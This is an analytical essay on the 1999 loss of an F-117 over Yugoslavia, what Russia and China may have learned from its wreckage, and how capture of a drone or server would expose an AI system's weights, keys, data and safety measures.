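# The captured F-117 and captured AI systems: what an adversary's forensic access does to secret weights and safety measures

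## The aircraft lost in 1999 and the parts of an AI system that can be lost

On the evening of 27 March 1999, a Yugoslav missile unit shot down a United States Air Force F-117 Nighthawk northwest of Belgrade. The F-117 was a stealth aircraft, shaped and coated to reflect very little energy back to a radar. This was the first loss of a stealth aircraft in combat. The pilot escaped, but the wreck stayed in a Serbian field. Russian officials later said they had studied it, and according to several accounts, Chinese agents bought pieces.

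Armed forces have long taken captured equipment apart to learn how it works, how to copy it or how to defeat it, a practice called forensic exploitation. An adversary can also obtain an artificial intelligence (AI) system from a drone that comes down behind enemy lines or from a stolen server. What the adversary gains depends on which parts of the system were on the drone or server.

### The loss of Vega 31

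NATO had begun bombing Yugoslavia three days earlier, to force President Slobodan Milošević to stop abuses against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Lieutenant Colonel Dale Zelko, callsign Vega 31, was flying his third mission of the war. In *The Unthinkable, the Unimaginable Happened*, a lecture at the Air Force's museum, he recalled that he had just bombed a command centre in Belgrade and turned northwest when he saw two missiles rise through low cloud. The first passed over him, close enough to rock the aircraft. The second threw it into a violent roll that pinned him against the canopy, and he had to strain to reach the ejection handles.

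The pilot landed in open farmland, hid, and waited for the rescue helicopters. The Air Force historian Haulman (2009) writes in *Manned Aircraft Losses over the Former Yugoslavia, 1994-1999* that he was rescued within eight hours of the hit. *The Night They Saved Vega 31* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006) gives the time as a little over six hours. The aircraft crashed near the village of Buđanovci, about 28 miles from Belgrade, and civilians and journalists gathered around it before American aircraft could bomb it.

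The 3rd Battalion of Yugoslavia's 250th Air Defence Missile Brigade, under Zoltán Dani, fired the missiles. It used the S-125, a Soviet system from the 1960s that NATO calls the SA-3.

### How stealth works

A radar sends out a pulse of radio energy and detects the echo. The strength of the echo depends on the object's radar cross-section, the area of an idealised reflector that would return the same echo. The cross-section can be far smaller or far larger than the object itself.

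The U.S. Air Force Academy's *The Radar Range Equation*, a course text, works out the echo by following the power on its way out and again on its way back. On the way out the pulse spreads over an ever larger sphere, so the power reaching each square metre of the target falls with the square of the distance *R*. The target scatters a share in proportion to its cross-section σ. That echo spreads out in its turn and weakens by the square of the distance a second time. The power that arrives back at the radar is therefore proportional to σ/*R*⁴. Set this equal to the faintest echo that the radar can pick out, solve for the distance, and the greatest range of detection comes out as

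$$R_{\text{max}} \propto \sigma^{1/4}$$

Detection range varies with the fourth root of radar cross-section, so large cuts in cross-section produce only modest cuts in range. Dividing the cross-section by 10 reduces the range by 44 percent, the figure given in *The Radar Game*, an article published in Air & Space Forces Magazine the month before the 1999 loss. According to Westwick's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021), the sponsors of the American stealth programme of 1974 set out to cut the distance at which Soviet radars could detect an aircraft to a tenth. That requires cutting the cross-section to (1/10)⁴, or one ten-thousandth, of its original value. Westwick notes that an aircraft physically smaller by that factor would be about as big as a gnat. The stealth aircraft had to be large enough to carry a pilot and bombs.

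The benefit was still large. A radar that detects an ordinary aircraft at 100 km would detect the stealthy one at 10 km, so it would cover only a hundredth of the area. Radar sites whose coverage used to overlap would then have wide gaps between them.

The F-117 evaded radar mainly because of its shape. Until the 1970s, engineers trying to shrink an aircraft's echo had relied on radar-absorbing materials and internal structure, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Denys Overholser, Stealth Pioneer Whose Work Led to the F-117* recounts. Overholser, an engineer at the aircraft maker Lockheed, had found a neglected paper by the Russian mathematician Pyotr Ufimtsev on how objects scatter radar waves, which suggested shaping the aircraft instead. The computers of the day could not calculate the echo of a curved aircraft from every angle. Overholser therefore simplified the aircraft as well as improving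 the software, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Unconventional Weapon*, and so the F-117 had no curved surfaces. A flat plate reflects radar much as a mirror reflects torchlight, sending nearly all the energy in one direction, which is away from the radar unless the plate faces it squarely. A linoleum-like material over the plates absorbed part of what remained.

The F-117's stealth works better at some angles than at others. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001) reports that Lockheed's experts said after the loss that an ordinary banking turn can multiply the aircraft's radar cross-section by 100 or more. Detection range grows with the fourth root of the cross-section, so a hundredfold increase makes the aircraft visible to radar from about three times as far away. Opening the weapons bay doors also briefly strengthens its radar echo.

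How well shaping works also depends on wavelength, because flat plates steer an echo cleanly only if they are many wavelengths across. The designers had optimised the aircraft against the radars that aim missiles, which use short waves. Shaping does much less against the many older warning radars that use waves a metre or more long, and *The Radar Game* acknowledged that very low-frequency radars might often detect a stealth aircraft. But such radars are imprecise. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, the old Soviet sets could not measure height and gave only a rough direction and distance, so they could not guide a missile by themselves.

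### How the missile crew found it

Accounts of the tracking differ, and not only between the two sides.

The fullest account from the Serbian side is *Shooting down the stealth fighter* (2024), written for the twenty-fifth anniversary. It reports that an ordinary P-18, a long-wave warning radar, showed a target 23 km away and closing. Dani ordered the crew to switch on the short-wave radar that aims the missiles. Twice the operators failed to centre the target and had to stop transmitting, since an American missile that homes in on radar emissions could have reached them in under half a minute. On the third try they held the target, and they launched two missiles at a distance of about 13 km. One hit at 20:42, though the crew did not know what type of aircraft they had hit.

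According to the same account, nobody had modified the radar. But in his first interview with Western media, published as the Irish Examiner's *Serbian commander used ‘innovation’ to down stealth fighter*, Dani described "a little innovation" to the old missile system. He said it involved electromagnetic waves but kept the rest secret, so outsiders cannot check his claim. An unmodified radar is the simpler explanation, because stealth's known weakness at long wavelengths already accounts for the first sighting.

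American investigators put more weight on planning and luck. Two weeks after the loss, Deseret News reported in *Tactics and luck likely brought down stealth fighter* (1999) that a secret Air Force inquiry suspected a chain of observers, perhaps starting with spies who watched the F-117s take off in Italy. Radar operators would have known from the observers' timings when and where to look, and brief glimpses from scattered radars might then have been enough to locate the aircraft. One senior officer said that whoever did it had "won the lotto that night". Lambeth adds some alleged American mistakes: the F-117s had flown roughly the same routes four nights running, the aircraft that should have jammed Serbian radars was 80 to 100 miles away, and the fighters that might have scared the missile crew into keeping its radar off had gone home. Ten years after the loss, Haulman still listed several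 possible explanations without choosing one.

These versions agree more than their tellers admit. Each includes some advance warning, followed by a very short use of radar at close range. They differ on how much of the warning came from an organised network. Nobody's memory of the finer details seems fully reliable. Zelko says the second missile hit him, while the Serbian account says the first did. Dani recalled a moonless night, while Zelko recalled an almost full moon.

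Nobody disputes that Dani's crew shot the aircraft down before anyone on their side had a wreck to study. Dani had taken an interest in the F-117 long before the war and had concluded that "there are no invisible aircraft, but only less visible". American pilots knew this too; Zelko told his audience, "we're not invisible". A determined opponent could work out a lot about the F-117's weaknesses from physics, published descriptions and watching it fly.

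### What an AI system consists of

The part of an AI system most like the F-117's secret shape is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A modern AI model is a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a camera image or a typed question, into an output, and the weights determine what the calculation does. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs are good. The weights of a leading model are the result of an enormous amount of computing.

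Running a model's weights requires code that specifies how the numbers fit together, in what order to multiply and add them, and how to spread the work over a particular chip. Much of this software is public and standard, though a developer may keep its own variations secret.

A working system also stores data, which may include maps, reference pictures of targets and a flight log on a drone, or internal documents and records of conversations on a company's server. A captor can learn more about the owner's plans from such data than from the model. The system also holds keys, which are secret numbers a few dozen bytes long that unlock encrypted files or prove to a network that a device is genuine. Whoever holds a key can read everything it protects, and can perhaps pose as the lost device until the owner cancels the key.

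Safety measures are whatever keeps a model from harmful use or behaviour. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and that training changes the weights, so anyone who copies the weights copies its effects too. Filters on questions and answers, monitoring for misuse, and rules about who may have an account are separate programs and procedures, so someone who steals only the weights does not get them.

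### Where the weights sit, and how large they are

How much of this a captor gets depends first on where the weights are stored. A field device, meaning a drone, vehicle or other machine that carries its own model, stores them in an onboard chip or memory card. If the device is lost in hostile territory, the finder can examine it for months without interference from the owner. A hospital, bank or ministry may run a model on a server in its own building so that its data never leave, and the developer then has to rely on the customer's locks and staff to protect the weights. If the model runs in the developer's own data centre, the weights stay there while users send requests and receive answers over the network. An outsider then has to break in, recruit an insider or make do with the answers.

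Some developers publish their models' weights. A drone that carries one of these models has no secret weights to lose, unless its owner has trained the model further on private data and kept the new weights secret.

Size does much to decide which of these places a model can occupy. The calculation is short:

$$\text{size in bytes} = \frac{\text{number of parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

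Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 32 billion bits, or 4 gigabytes (GB), which fits in the memory of a good phone or of the small computers that drones carry. A model with 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 terabyte (TB), 250 times as much. A portable drive can hold that file, but running the model at a useful speed takes several data-centre processors working together.

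Developers can store each parameter in fewer bits, which saves memory but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. At 16 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model would need 16 GB. Field devices have limited memory and battery power, so their builders have good reason to accept the loss of accuracy. The models most exposed to physical capture therefore tend to be small, while the largest usually stay in secure buildings.

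### Copying and countering

A captor can use a captured system to build or run an equivalent one (copying) or to defeat similar systems still in service (countering). With the F-117, copying would mean using the wreck to help design a Russian or Chinese stealth aircraft, and countering would mean developing a radar or tactic that made the remaining F-117s easier to hit.

Paul Kaminski, the Air Force's first F-117 programme manager and later the Pentagon's head of acquisition, made this distinction within days of the loss. Lambeth reports that Kaminski worried mainly that the wreck would eventually help an enemy develop its own stealth technology, and less that it would put the F-117 itself at greater risk.

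A captor can copy an AI system by loading the captured weights onto another machine and running them. Countering the system might mean finding a pattern of paint that a drone's target recognition mistakes for empty ground, or a wording that gets a harmful request past a model's training. Copying can help with countering, because a captor can test such tricks in private on a running copy before trying them on the systems still in use.

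An adversary can counter an aircraft without capturing one, however. Dani's battalion shot down the F-117 with an old radar and no wreckage to study, so the wreck helped with countering the aircraft only by adding to what the Yugoslavs, and anyone they chose to tell, already knew.

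## What Russia and China learned from the F-117 wreckage

Russian officials said they studied the wreck to develop air defences that could detect and destroy stealth aircraft. The evidence that China obtained pieces is weaker and rests mostly on what people in the Balkans said twelve years after the crash. Neither country has published measurements from the wreck, so outsiders have to use interviews, timing and the state of the debris to infer what each learned.

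### How pieces reached Russia

Lambeth records in a footnote that on 2 April 1999, six days after the loss, the Yugoslav government announced that it intended to give pieces of the aircraft to Russia. The announcement does not prove that Russia received any, and a government being bombed had good reason to publicize the support of a powerful ally. At about the same time, Aviation Week's *Russia targets remnants of the downed Night Hawk* described Russian researchers as eager to examine the technology but could not establish whether they had done so.

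Jeffrey Richelson, a historian of American intelligence, gave a firmer account in *When Secrets Crash* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001). He wrote that a Russian trade delegation visited the site within a week of the crash. He also reported that materials and system components were salvaged, but didn't say who took them or how he knew. He added that whether Moscow had gained anything "remains to be seen".

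In August 2001 two Aviation Week editors, David Fulghum and Robert Wall, went to Moscow for an air show and interviewed a Russian general in charge of air defence programmes. Nobody outside Russia was sure that it had the F-117 remains, but the editors asked what the Russians had learned from examining them, and the general answered in detail. *The Case Of The Missing F-117 Parts (2001)*, an Aviation Week retrospective, credits the editors with what some would call "low cunning". Their article, *Russians Admit Testing*, appeared in Aviation Week on 8 October 2001. According to its abstract, Russian officials were admitting for the first time that they were using the remains to help their air defences find and kill stealth aircraft.

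This is the best evidence in the affair, because the officials were describing their own country's work and the general seems to have confirmed it without planning to. But it all comes through one magazine, and the Russians had weapons to sell. The contents list of the same issue (Aviation Week, 2001) includes an article in which Russia's leading makers of surface-to-air missiles said their products could now detect stealth aircraft. A manufacturer making that claim would probably be happy for customers to know it had practised on a real one. Still, the basic fact that Russia had the pieces fits the rest of the evidence. Aviation Week's *Is Russia's F-117 Still On Active Duty?*, written after the Air Force had retired the F-117, says the Russians bought theirs from the Serbs in pieces.

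It is less certain what the Russians did with the pieces, because the details come third-hand. *Russian Engineers Admit Using F-117 Wreckage for Tests* is a forum post in which the user kinggodzilla87 reposted a summary published by the news site NewsMax in December 2001. According to the summary, engineers used the remains to test radio seekers, which steer a missile towards its target, and proximity fuses, which set off the warhead when they sense the target close by. A fuse may fire late or not at all if the target's skin reflects very little, so a fuse designer can learn something useful from even one real panel. The summary also says that the Russians had given a small number of their own tactical aircraft stealth treatment to serve as flying targets for the new defences, presumably because they could not use the wreckage for that.

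### What a broken aircraft can reveal

Popular accounts often describe the wreck of the F-117 lost in 1999 as nearly intact. It did come down in much larger sections than the F-117 that dived into a California hillside in July 1986, when an investigator quoted by Richelson called the structural breakup "almost absolute". The Associated Press (2011) reported that civilians carried off parts of the 1999 aircraft, some as big as small cars, from a wide stretch of farmland, and that Belgrade's aviation museum displays the left wing, the cockpit canopy and the ejection seat. According to CBS News' *China Denies Stealing U.S. Stealth Technology*, Milovan Azdejković, who headed a department at Belgrade's Military Technical Institute in 1999, said the Russians ended up with "an entire wing". If his account is accurate, this was presumably the right wing, since the museum has the left.

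Aviation Week's *From The Archives* reports that only sections of the F-117 had survived intact, which hampered the Russians in their main aim of determining how radar energy dissipated over the entire aircraft. In *Još jedna potvrda da su delovi oborenog F-117 dati Rusima?*, the Serbian aviation editor Vojinovic quotes a Russian engineer who told the magazine, "It's not the same as testing against an undamaged F-117." The engineer added that if they were given a complete stealth aircraft, they would then say how effective they were. This is more believable than the boasts in the same issue, because people who develop missiles for sale gain nothing by saying it.

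The engineer's difficulty follows from the physics of radar. Every panel, edge and gap on an aircraft returns its own small echo, and the radar receives the sum. Echoes are waves, so they reinforce or cancel one another depending on how far each has travelled. If part *i* has a radar cross-section σᵢ by itself and lies at a distance *rᵢ* from the radar, the standard approximation for the whole aircraft is

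$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \left| \sum_i \sqrt{\sigma_i}\; e^{\,j4\pi r_i/\lambda} \right|^2$$

where λ is the wavelength and *j* is the square root of −1. The exponential keeps track of the point in its cycle at which each wave arrives. Take two parts that reflect equally well. If their echoes arrive in step, the pair has four times the cross-section of one part, and if they arrive exactly out of step, the pair has none. At a wavelength of 3 cm, moving one part just 7.5 mm farther away is enough to go from the first case to the second, because the wave covers the extra distance twice. Someone who measures a bent wing and a heap of loose panels one at a time therefore cannot add up the results to get the echo of an F-117.

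Materials survive a crash better than shape does. An engineer can cut a sample from a torn panel, measure how much energy it absorbs at each wavelength and analyse what it contains. The Associated Press singled out two such features, neither of which is visible in a photograph: the F-117's absorbent coating and the nonmetallic honeycomb structure of its wing edges, which did not reflect radar.

The F-117's overall shape was no longer secret. The Air Force had acknowledged the aircraft in 1988 and often exhibited it at air shows, so the Russians could build a model from pictures. A Russian television documentary later showed a defence ministry institute that measured the radar echoes of models of the F-117 and many other aircraft, according to Aviation Week's retrospective. Such a model replaces much of what the crash destroyed, but it does not reproduce the finish of the real surface. In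 the F-117's early years, ground crews had to smooth over the gaps around its access panels with a special putty and let it cure for hours before a mission, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth* (2001) describes.

### Whether the wreck helped to produce the Su-57

Russia's stealth fighter first flew in 2010 as the Sukhoi T-50 and later entered service as the Su-57. Some accounts trace it to the wreck. The Associated Press called it "likely" that the Russians had learned about stealth from the lost aircraft, but cited nobody. Aviation Week went further in a look back, stating that "the same research" led to the T-50 and will contribute to a planned bomber.

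In context, that phrase covers much more than the wreck. The preceding passage describes the institute with the models, another Moscow institute's work on shrinking the radar echo of the older Su-27 fighter, and the Nebo, a long-wave warning radar. These make up a national programme on stealth and how to detect it, and the F-117 pieces were one input to it. The Nebo would have made sense without them, because stealth has long been less effective against long-wave radar.

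The CIA's Soviet-era study *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* judged from open publications that Soviet scientists understood the theory about as well as Americans did, but that their results did not match the best American work. Researchers in that position can make good use of a sample of a coating that works in service, so the wreck may well have helped the T-50's designers with materials. No public document or named engineer confirms that it did, and the only purpose Russian officials admitted to was improving air defence.

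### What China may have bought

China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, made its maiden flight on 11 January 2011, sooner than many analysts had expected. Twelve days later the Associated Press reported that Balkan military officials and other experts thought China had "in all probability" taken some of its know-how from the F-117.

The main source was Admiral Davor Domazet-Lošo, Croatia's military chief of staff during the Kosovo war. He said that, according to intelligence reports at the time, Chinese agents crisscrossed the area "buying up parts of the plane from local farmers". His position would have let him read such reports, which makes his account better than village hearsay. But nobody has published the reports, Croatia was an outsider with poor relations with Belgrade, and he was speaking twelve years later. He was less definite that China had used the parts to reverse-engineer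 stealth technology, which he described as something "we believe".

A senior Serbian military official, whom the agency did not name, confirmed only part of this. He said souvenir hunters had removed pieces and some had ended up "in the hands of foreign military attaches", but did not say which countries the attachés served.

The other people in the report relied on circumstantial evidence. Zoran Kusovac, a military consultant, said that Milošević's government routinely shared captured Western equipment with its Russian and Chinese allies, and that the F-117 was at the top of both countries' wish lists. Alexander Neill of the Royal United Services Institute in London found it "very plausible" that parts had reached China. Alexander Huang, a specialist on China's air force at Tamkang University in Taipei, said only that the admiral's claim "cannot be ruled out". The deputy director of the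 Belgrade museum recalled delegations from China, Russia and the United States, none of which showed interest in taking any part of the jet. His account is weak evidence either way, since the most interesting pieces could have left the country before the museum received its share.

Two days later Azdejković, the former department head, told the Belgrade newspaper Blic that "it was not just the Chinese who got parts" and that anyone who wanted them had taken them. He is the only named Serbian official among these witnesses to say outright that China had pieces. His old job would have brought him close to the matter, but he gave no details. Debris lay in open fields where anyone could collect it, so Chinese agents probably obtained some. It is unknown which pieces they got or what they learned from them. CBS News noted that nobody had offered direct evidence, or even a specific allegation,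 of how China had exploited the aircraft.

China responded through the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. An unnamed defence official dismissed the report as a smear and said it was "meaningless to respond to such speculations". The test pilot Xu Yongling told the paper that the J-20 was a "masterpiece" of Chinese innovation. He said F-117 technology was already "outdated" when the aircraft was shot down and could not be applied to a next-generation fighter, according to an AFP report, *China paper dismisses report that stealth tech stolen* (2011). The official and Xu denied that the wreck contributed to the J-20, but their statements leave open whether China ever had any of it.

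Xu's argument is reasonable for shape, since designers had long since stopped using flat plates and the J-20 is curved. It is less convincing for materials, because a coating that is old by American standards may still be better than what another country can make.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the denial "specious". In CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?* he argued that China had been helping Serbia during the war, and that sharing the wreckage would have been a natural way for Serbia to repay it. As a precedent, he described a Chinese rocket that exploded on launch while carrying an American satellite. Hundreds of people searched the crash site, and the Chinese tested the pieces of the satellite to find out how it worked. But Lewis concluded that there was not enough data to say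 whether the J-20 contains illicitly acquired American technology.

According to one speculative account, the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was storing parts of the F-117, and the United States bombed it in May 1999 to destroy them. The bombing killed three people. Western diplomats have said that China kept an intelligence post in the building, and Neill inferred from this that the Serbs and Chinese were sharing intelligence. But the Associated Press, which reported both the post and the bombing, described the strike as a mistake, and none of the people it quoted said the embassy held any wreckage.

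### The American argument over how much it mattered

American officials disagreed from the start about the value of the wreckage. Major General Bruce Carlson, the Air Force's director of operational requirements, said at a Pentagon briefing that the effect would be "minimal" if Serbia passed some of the technology to Moscow. Other senior officials argued that the F-117's stealth features dated from the 1970s and no longer needed protecting.

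The Air Force had treated wreckage differently when the aircraft's existence was a secret. After the 1986 crash in California, Richelson writes, a team dug up and sifted the soil for a thousand feet beyond the last recognisable debris, then scattered the remains of an older jet to mislead anyone who came looking. A television crew that landed the day after the guards left still filled three bags with fragments.

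Paul Kaminski, the former F-117 programme manager, worried about copying. He said that some of the aircraft's technology might no longer lead the field in the United States but was "certainly ahead of what some potential adversaries have".

Carlson and Kaminski disagreed largely because they had different adversaries in mind. Carlson was talking about Moscow, whose scientists knew the theory well and had been following American stealth for more than twenty years. Kaminski was talking about potential adversaries in general, over a longer period. China was much further behind than Russia. In the mid-1990s its industry was struggling to build fighters of 1970s design and trailed its foreign counterparts by 20 to 30 years, according to Cheung (2011). The same square metre of coating could have taught engineers in Chengdu, where the J-20 was built, far more than it taught those in Moscow. Carlson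 may have been roughly right about Russia and Kaminski right about China, though Carlson, as a serving general during a war, also had reason to be reassuring.

Two years later the Air Force still claimed to be calm. In *Two Decades of Stealth*, General John Jumper, the head of Air Combat Command, said "It doesn't worry me." He thought it would be "very, very hard to duplicate" a stealth aircraft from pieces alone, because so much depended on experience in making one. John Somerlot, a stealth expert at Lockheed Martin, agreed but admitted that the company would rather it had not happened.

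An unnamed programme official in the same article said that adversaries trying to counter the F-117 had already had 13 years to watch it, and that putting a micrometer on some of its parts would not tell them much more. The Air Force's own specialists, he said, looked for weaknesses in stealth with all the data on the aircraft and still found it "a challenge". If this is accurate, there was a rough limit to how much the wreck could help an air defence designer, since no one examining broken parts could know more than people with the complete design. Outsiders cannot check his account, and he had a programme to defend, but the Air Force's conduct was consistent with it. The Air Force kept flying the F-117 over Yugoslavia, and its maintenance superintendent for the type said the loss had led to no change orders. Technicians also kept improving the coatings and how they applied them, so a sample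 from 1999 matched the aircraft still in service a little less each year.

### Other routes to the same knowledge

Long before 1999, stealth know-how was leaking by other routes, several of them better documented than the sale of souvenirs by Serbian farmers.

The earliest source was the press. Westwick recounts that the Soviets knew about the stealth programme by 1975, within a year of the first concept studies, just by reading American trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harold Brown's "Invisible" Aircraft* reports that by 1980 the leaks were so detailed that Brown, the defence secretary, could no longer deny the programme and confirmed it.

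The CIA's ten-page memorandum *US Stealth Programs and Technology: Soviet Exploitation of the Western Press* (1988) concluded that the Soviets "likely have a good understanding" of American stealth programmes and technology, and that they had begun a stealth programme of their own. It was written eleven years before anyone in Moscow could have handled a piece of an F-117. One journalist, Bill Sweetman, accounted for 40 percent of the references to Western press reports in Soviet writing on stealth, according to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*.

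A Soviet planner could learn from magazines that stealth existed and broadly how it worked, but not how well. Westwick notes that published estimates of the radar cross-section of the B-2, the stealth bomber that followed the F-117, ranged from 0.000001 to 5 square metres, a factor of 5 million. By the fourth-root rule, a radar that could detect an aircraft with the highest figure at 100 km would detect one with the lowest at only about 2 km. A piece of the real skin could have resolved some of that uncertainty, at least about the materials.

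Spies could answer more questions than the wreckage could. Westwick describes a vigorous Soviet effort to penetrate American aerospace firms, including the companies building stealth aircraft. The best-documented Chinese case is that of Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2. In August 2010 a court convicted him on 14 counts, including communicating national defence information to aid a foreign nation. Prosecutors said that he had helped China design a stealth cruise missile and had made at least $110,000 by selling military secrets. His lawyers argued that he had supplied only unclassified information. A judge sentenced him to 32 years in prison in January 2011, the day before the Global Times published China's denial about the F-117.

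The evidence against Gowadia was tested at trial, whereas the account of China buying wreckage relies on recollections. As a designer, he could also explain why a shape or material works, say which alternatives failed and correct a client's mistakes, which is help a client could not get from a broken panel.

Stealth information may also have leaked through computer networks. Lewis writes that around the turn of the century Chinese hackers allegedly broke into a military research centre at China Lake, California, and took files on stealth. He cites no document for the break-in. He adds that some stealth information may have been among the three to four terabytes of unclassified material that foreign intruders took from the Pentagon's networks over the following decade.

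China's aircraft industry was also improving for reasons that had little to do with stealth. Cheung credits major reforms and considerable Russian assistance for its newer fighters. Lewis describes how Chinese staff at a Shanghai plant where McDonnell Douglas assembled airliners in the early 1990s photographed and measured the manufacturing equipment when the building was empty. Israeli defence firms also helped before the United States pressed Israel to stop. Buck McKeon, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that China had copied the J-20 from a Russian jet.

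The J-20 has so many possible contributors that outsiders cannot tell from the finished aircraft what the wreck added. Measuring that would require comparing it with a J-20 built without knowledge from the wreck, and none exists. China put the J-20 into service in 2017, 18 years after the shootdown, which is long enough for a capable industry to have worked out a good deal by itself. Outsiders also do not know how good the aircraft is. China may have as many as 300, but Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) still calls its stealth unproven.

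The different sources of know-how probably also reinforced one another. Lewis suggests that the China Lake files "in combination with" material from the F-117 could have given a stealth programme a significant boost. A sample shows what a coating is made of, and a stolen test report might show how it should perform and why its makers chose it. An engineer with both could learn things that neither would reveal alone, so there would be no sensible way to divide the credit between them. Chinese laboratory records, or a coating from an early J-20 that closely matched the F-117's, could show that the wreck played a part, but no such evidence has become public.

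## Why a wrecked aircraft is hard to copy and a file of weights is not

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) expands General Jumper's point about experience into a theory of why states now struggle to copy each other's best weapons. The theory explains a good deal about aircraft but much less about a file of weights.

### Why advanced weapons became harder to imitate

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that the growing complexity of weapons has undermined two conditions a latecomer needs to benefit from copying. The first is absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, factories and skilled people to turn someone else's design into a working weapon. The second is that the maker's know-how must reach the copier before the weapon is out of date. Many scholars of international relations assume that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy what works, skip the leader's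 dead ends and spend the savings on improvements. The Gillis agree that this was true around 1900.

"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" reports that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two components may interfere with each other, and *n* components make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 300 components to 300,000 raises the number of pairs about a millionfold, from some 45,000 to 45 billion. Most of those pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software adds to the work. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Stealth also leaves very little room for error, since three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil an aircraft's low radar echo.

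Much of the knowledge needed to build an aircraft is tacit. People and workshops hold it, and neither a finished object nor a document reveals it. An employee with thirty years in manufacturing may recognise that one design will be easier to make than another without being able to say exactly why. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. When the United States needed more of a material code-named Fogbank to refurbish its nuclear warheads, it had few records of the 1980s process, and nearly all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. A rival cannot solve the problem by recruiting one engineer, because each engineer knows only a fraction of the whole. A team of fifty designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 engineers have worked on the F-35.

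Westwick describes the same difficulty on the shop floor. Kelly Johnson, who founded the Lockheed division that later built the F-117, declared that the Soviets could not replicate his SR-71 spy plane even with the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium. Nobody tested that claim, but the F-117's own builders struggled with its materials. Many of the radar-absorbing materials changed with temperature, pressure and humidity, and a Lockheed manager said it was as if they had a metabolism. Lockheed kept designers and production staff in one building so that workers could tell the designers when a part was impossible to make. A captor who recovers a panel has the design that came out of those conversations but not the reasons for it.

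The Gillis test their theory on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship with the firepower of two or three older ones. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and the admiral who ran its navy had obstructed research on turbines, the engines that gave *Dreadnought* its speed. Germany still copied the ship within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916 the two fleets shot almost equally well, with 2.45 percent of British shells hitting and 2.3 percent of German ones.

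The Gillis judged that after twenty years of work, China's stealth fighter was still inferior to the American F-22. China should have had an easier time than Germany. It began work on the fighter in the late 1990s with the help of foreign investment, imported aircraft and cyber espionage on a huge scale, and its economy grew by 3,092 percent between 1991 and 2017, against 88 percent for Germany between 1890 and 1916.

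Comparing two cases a century apart cannot separate the effect of complexity from everything else that changed in between, and the J-20's stealth is unproven. The theory's account of how factories work is more convincing than this comparison.

### Objections to the theory

Robert Farley, a professor who debated the Gillis in the online magazine The Diplomat, objected that China was still ahead of every country except the United States. The Gillis replied there in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that second place may be worth little in a contest between hiders and seekers, where a tiny defect can give an aircraft away. They also stressed how slowly stealth had spread. Ufimtsev published his theory in 1962, yet by 2019 no country except the United States had fielded a bomber like the B-2. They say the F-117 wreck should have helped stealth spread faster, and write that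 Russia and China examined it "extensively", which overstates the evidence for China.

Before the Gillis wrote their article, the political scientist Michael Horowitz had warned that growing overlap with commercial industry could make military technology "lootable". The Gillis named him among the scholars they thought mistaken. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in the same journal, and the exchange was published as *Correspondence* (2019), with the Gillis as co-authors. The original article had argued that civilian factories offer no short cut to advanced weapons, because stealth has no civilian use and the machine tools for military jet engines are more precise than any commercial company needs. This is a good argument about aircraft, but AI models run on chips and software that companies routinely sell to one another, so Horowitz's warning fits them much better.

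Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady in an interview for The Diplomat that the most common objection to the theory was that a state with enough political will finds a way to copy a weapon. He replied that will cannot replace experience. China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. He said imitation had become much harder but not impossible, and he accepted that the means of defeating a weapon often cost far less than the weapon. The theory therefore explains why a weapon is hard to copy, but it gives little reason to think the weapon is hard to counter, as Dani's battalion had shown by shooting down the F-117.

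### The bomber that the Soviet Union copied whole

The Soviet Union once copied one of the most advanced aircraft of its day, the American B-29 bomber. In July 1944 a B-29 damaged in a raid on Manchuria landed at Vladivostok. Two more landed in the following months and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union kept all four, and in June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft exactly within two years, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, about 23 months after the order.

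Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, kept a second as a reference and flew a third. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 drawings, according to CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'*, which reported the findings of a twelve-year Smithsonian investigation. People at 900 factories and research institutes worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, under threat of exile to Siberia.

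Even with a complete aircraft to copy, the Soviet engineers had to redesign much of it. Soviet mills could not roll aluminium sheet to American dimensions, so the engineers had to check for each part whether a slightly thicker or thinner metric sheet would be strong enough. They still kept the aircraft within one percent of its planned weight. They also had to work out what the American plastics and lubricants were made of, and reproduce a system of early computers that aimed the guns by remote control.

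The original B-29 programme cost about $3 billion, more than the project that built the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union spent more on its copy than on any earlier aircraft, and eventually built about 850. The spending also gave it a modern aircraft industry, down to the smallest parts suppliers, and that industry probably mattered more in the end than the bombers.

The Tu-4 fits the Gillis' theory in most respects. Soviet industry already had much of the absorptive capacity it needed. It had built American Wright engines under licence for years, so it could replace the B-29's engines with its own. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Tupolev was also developing a similar bomber, which it dropped to make the copy.

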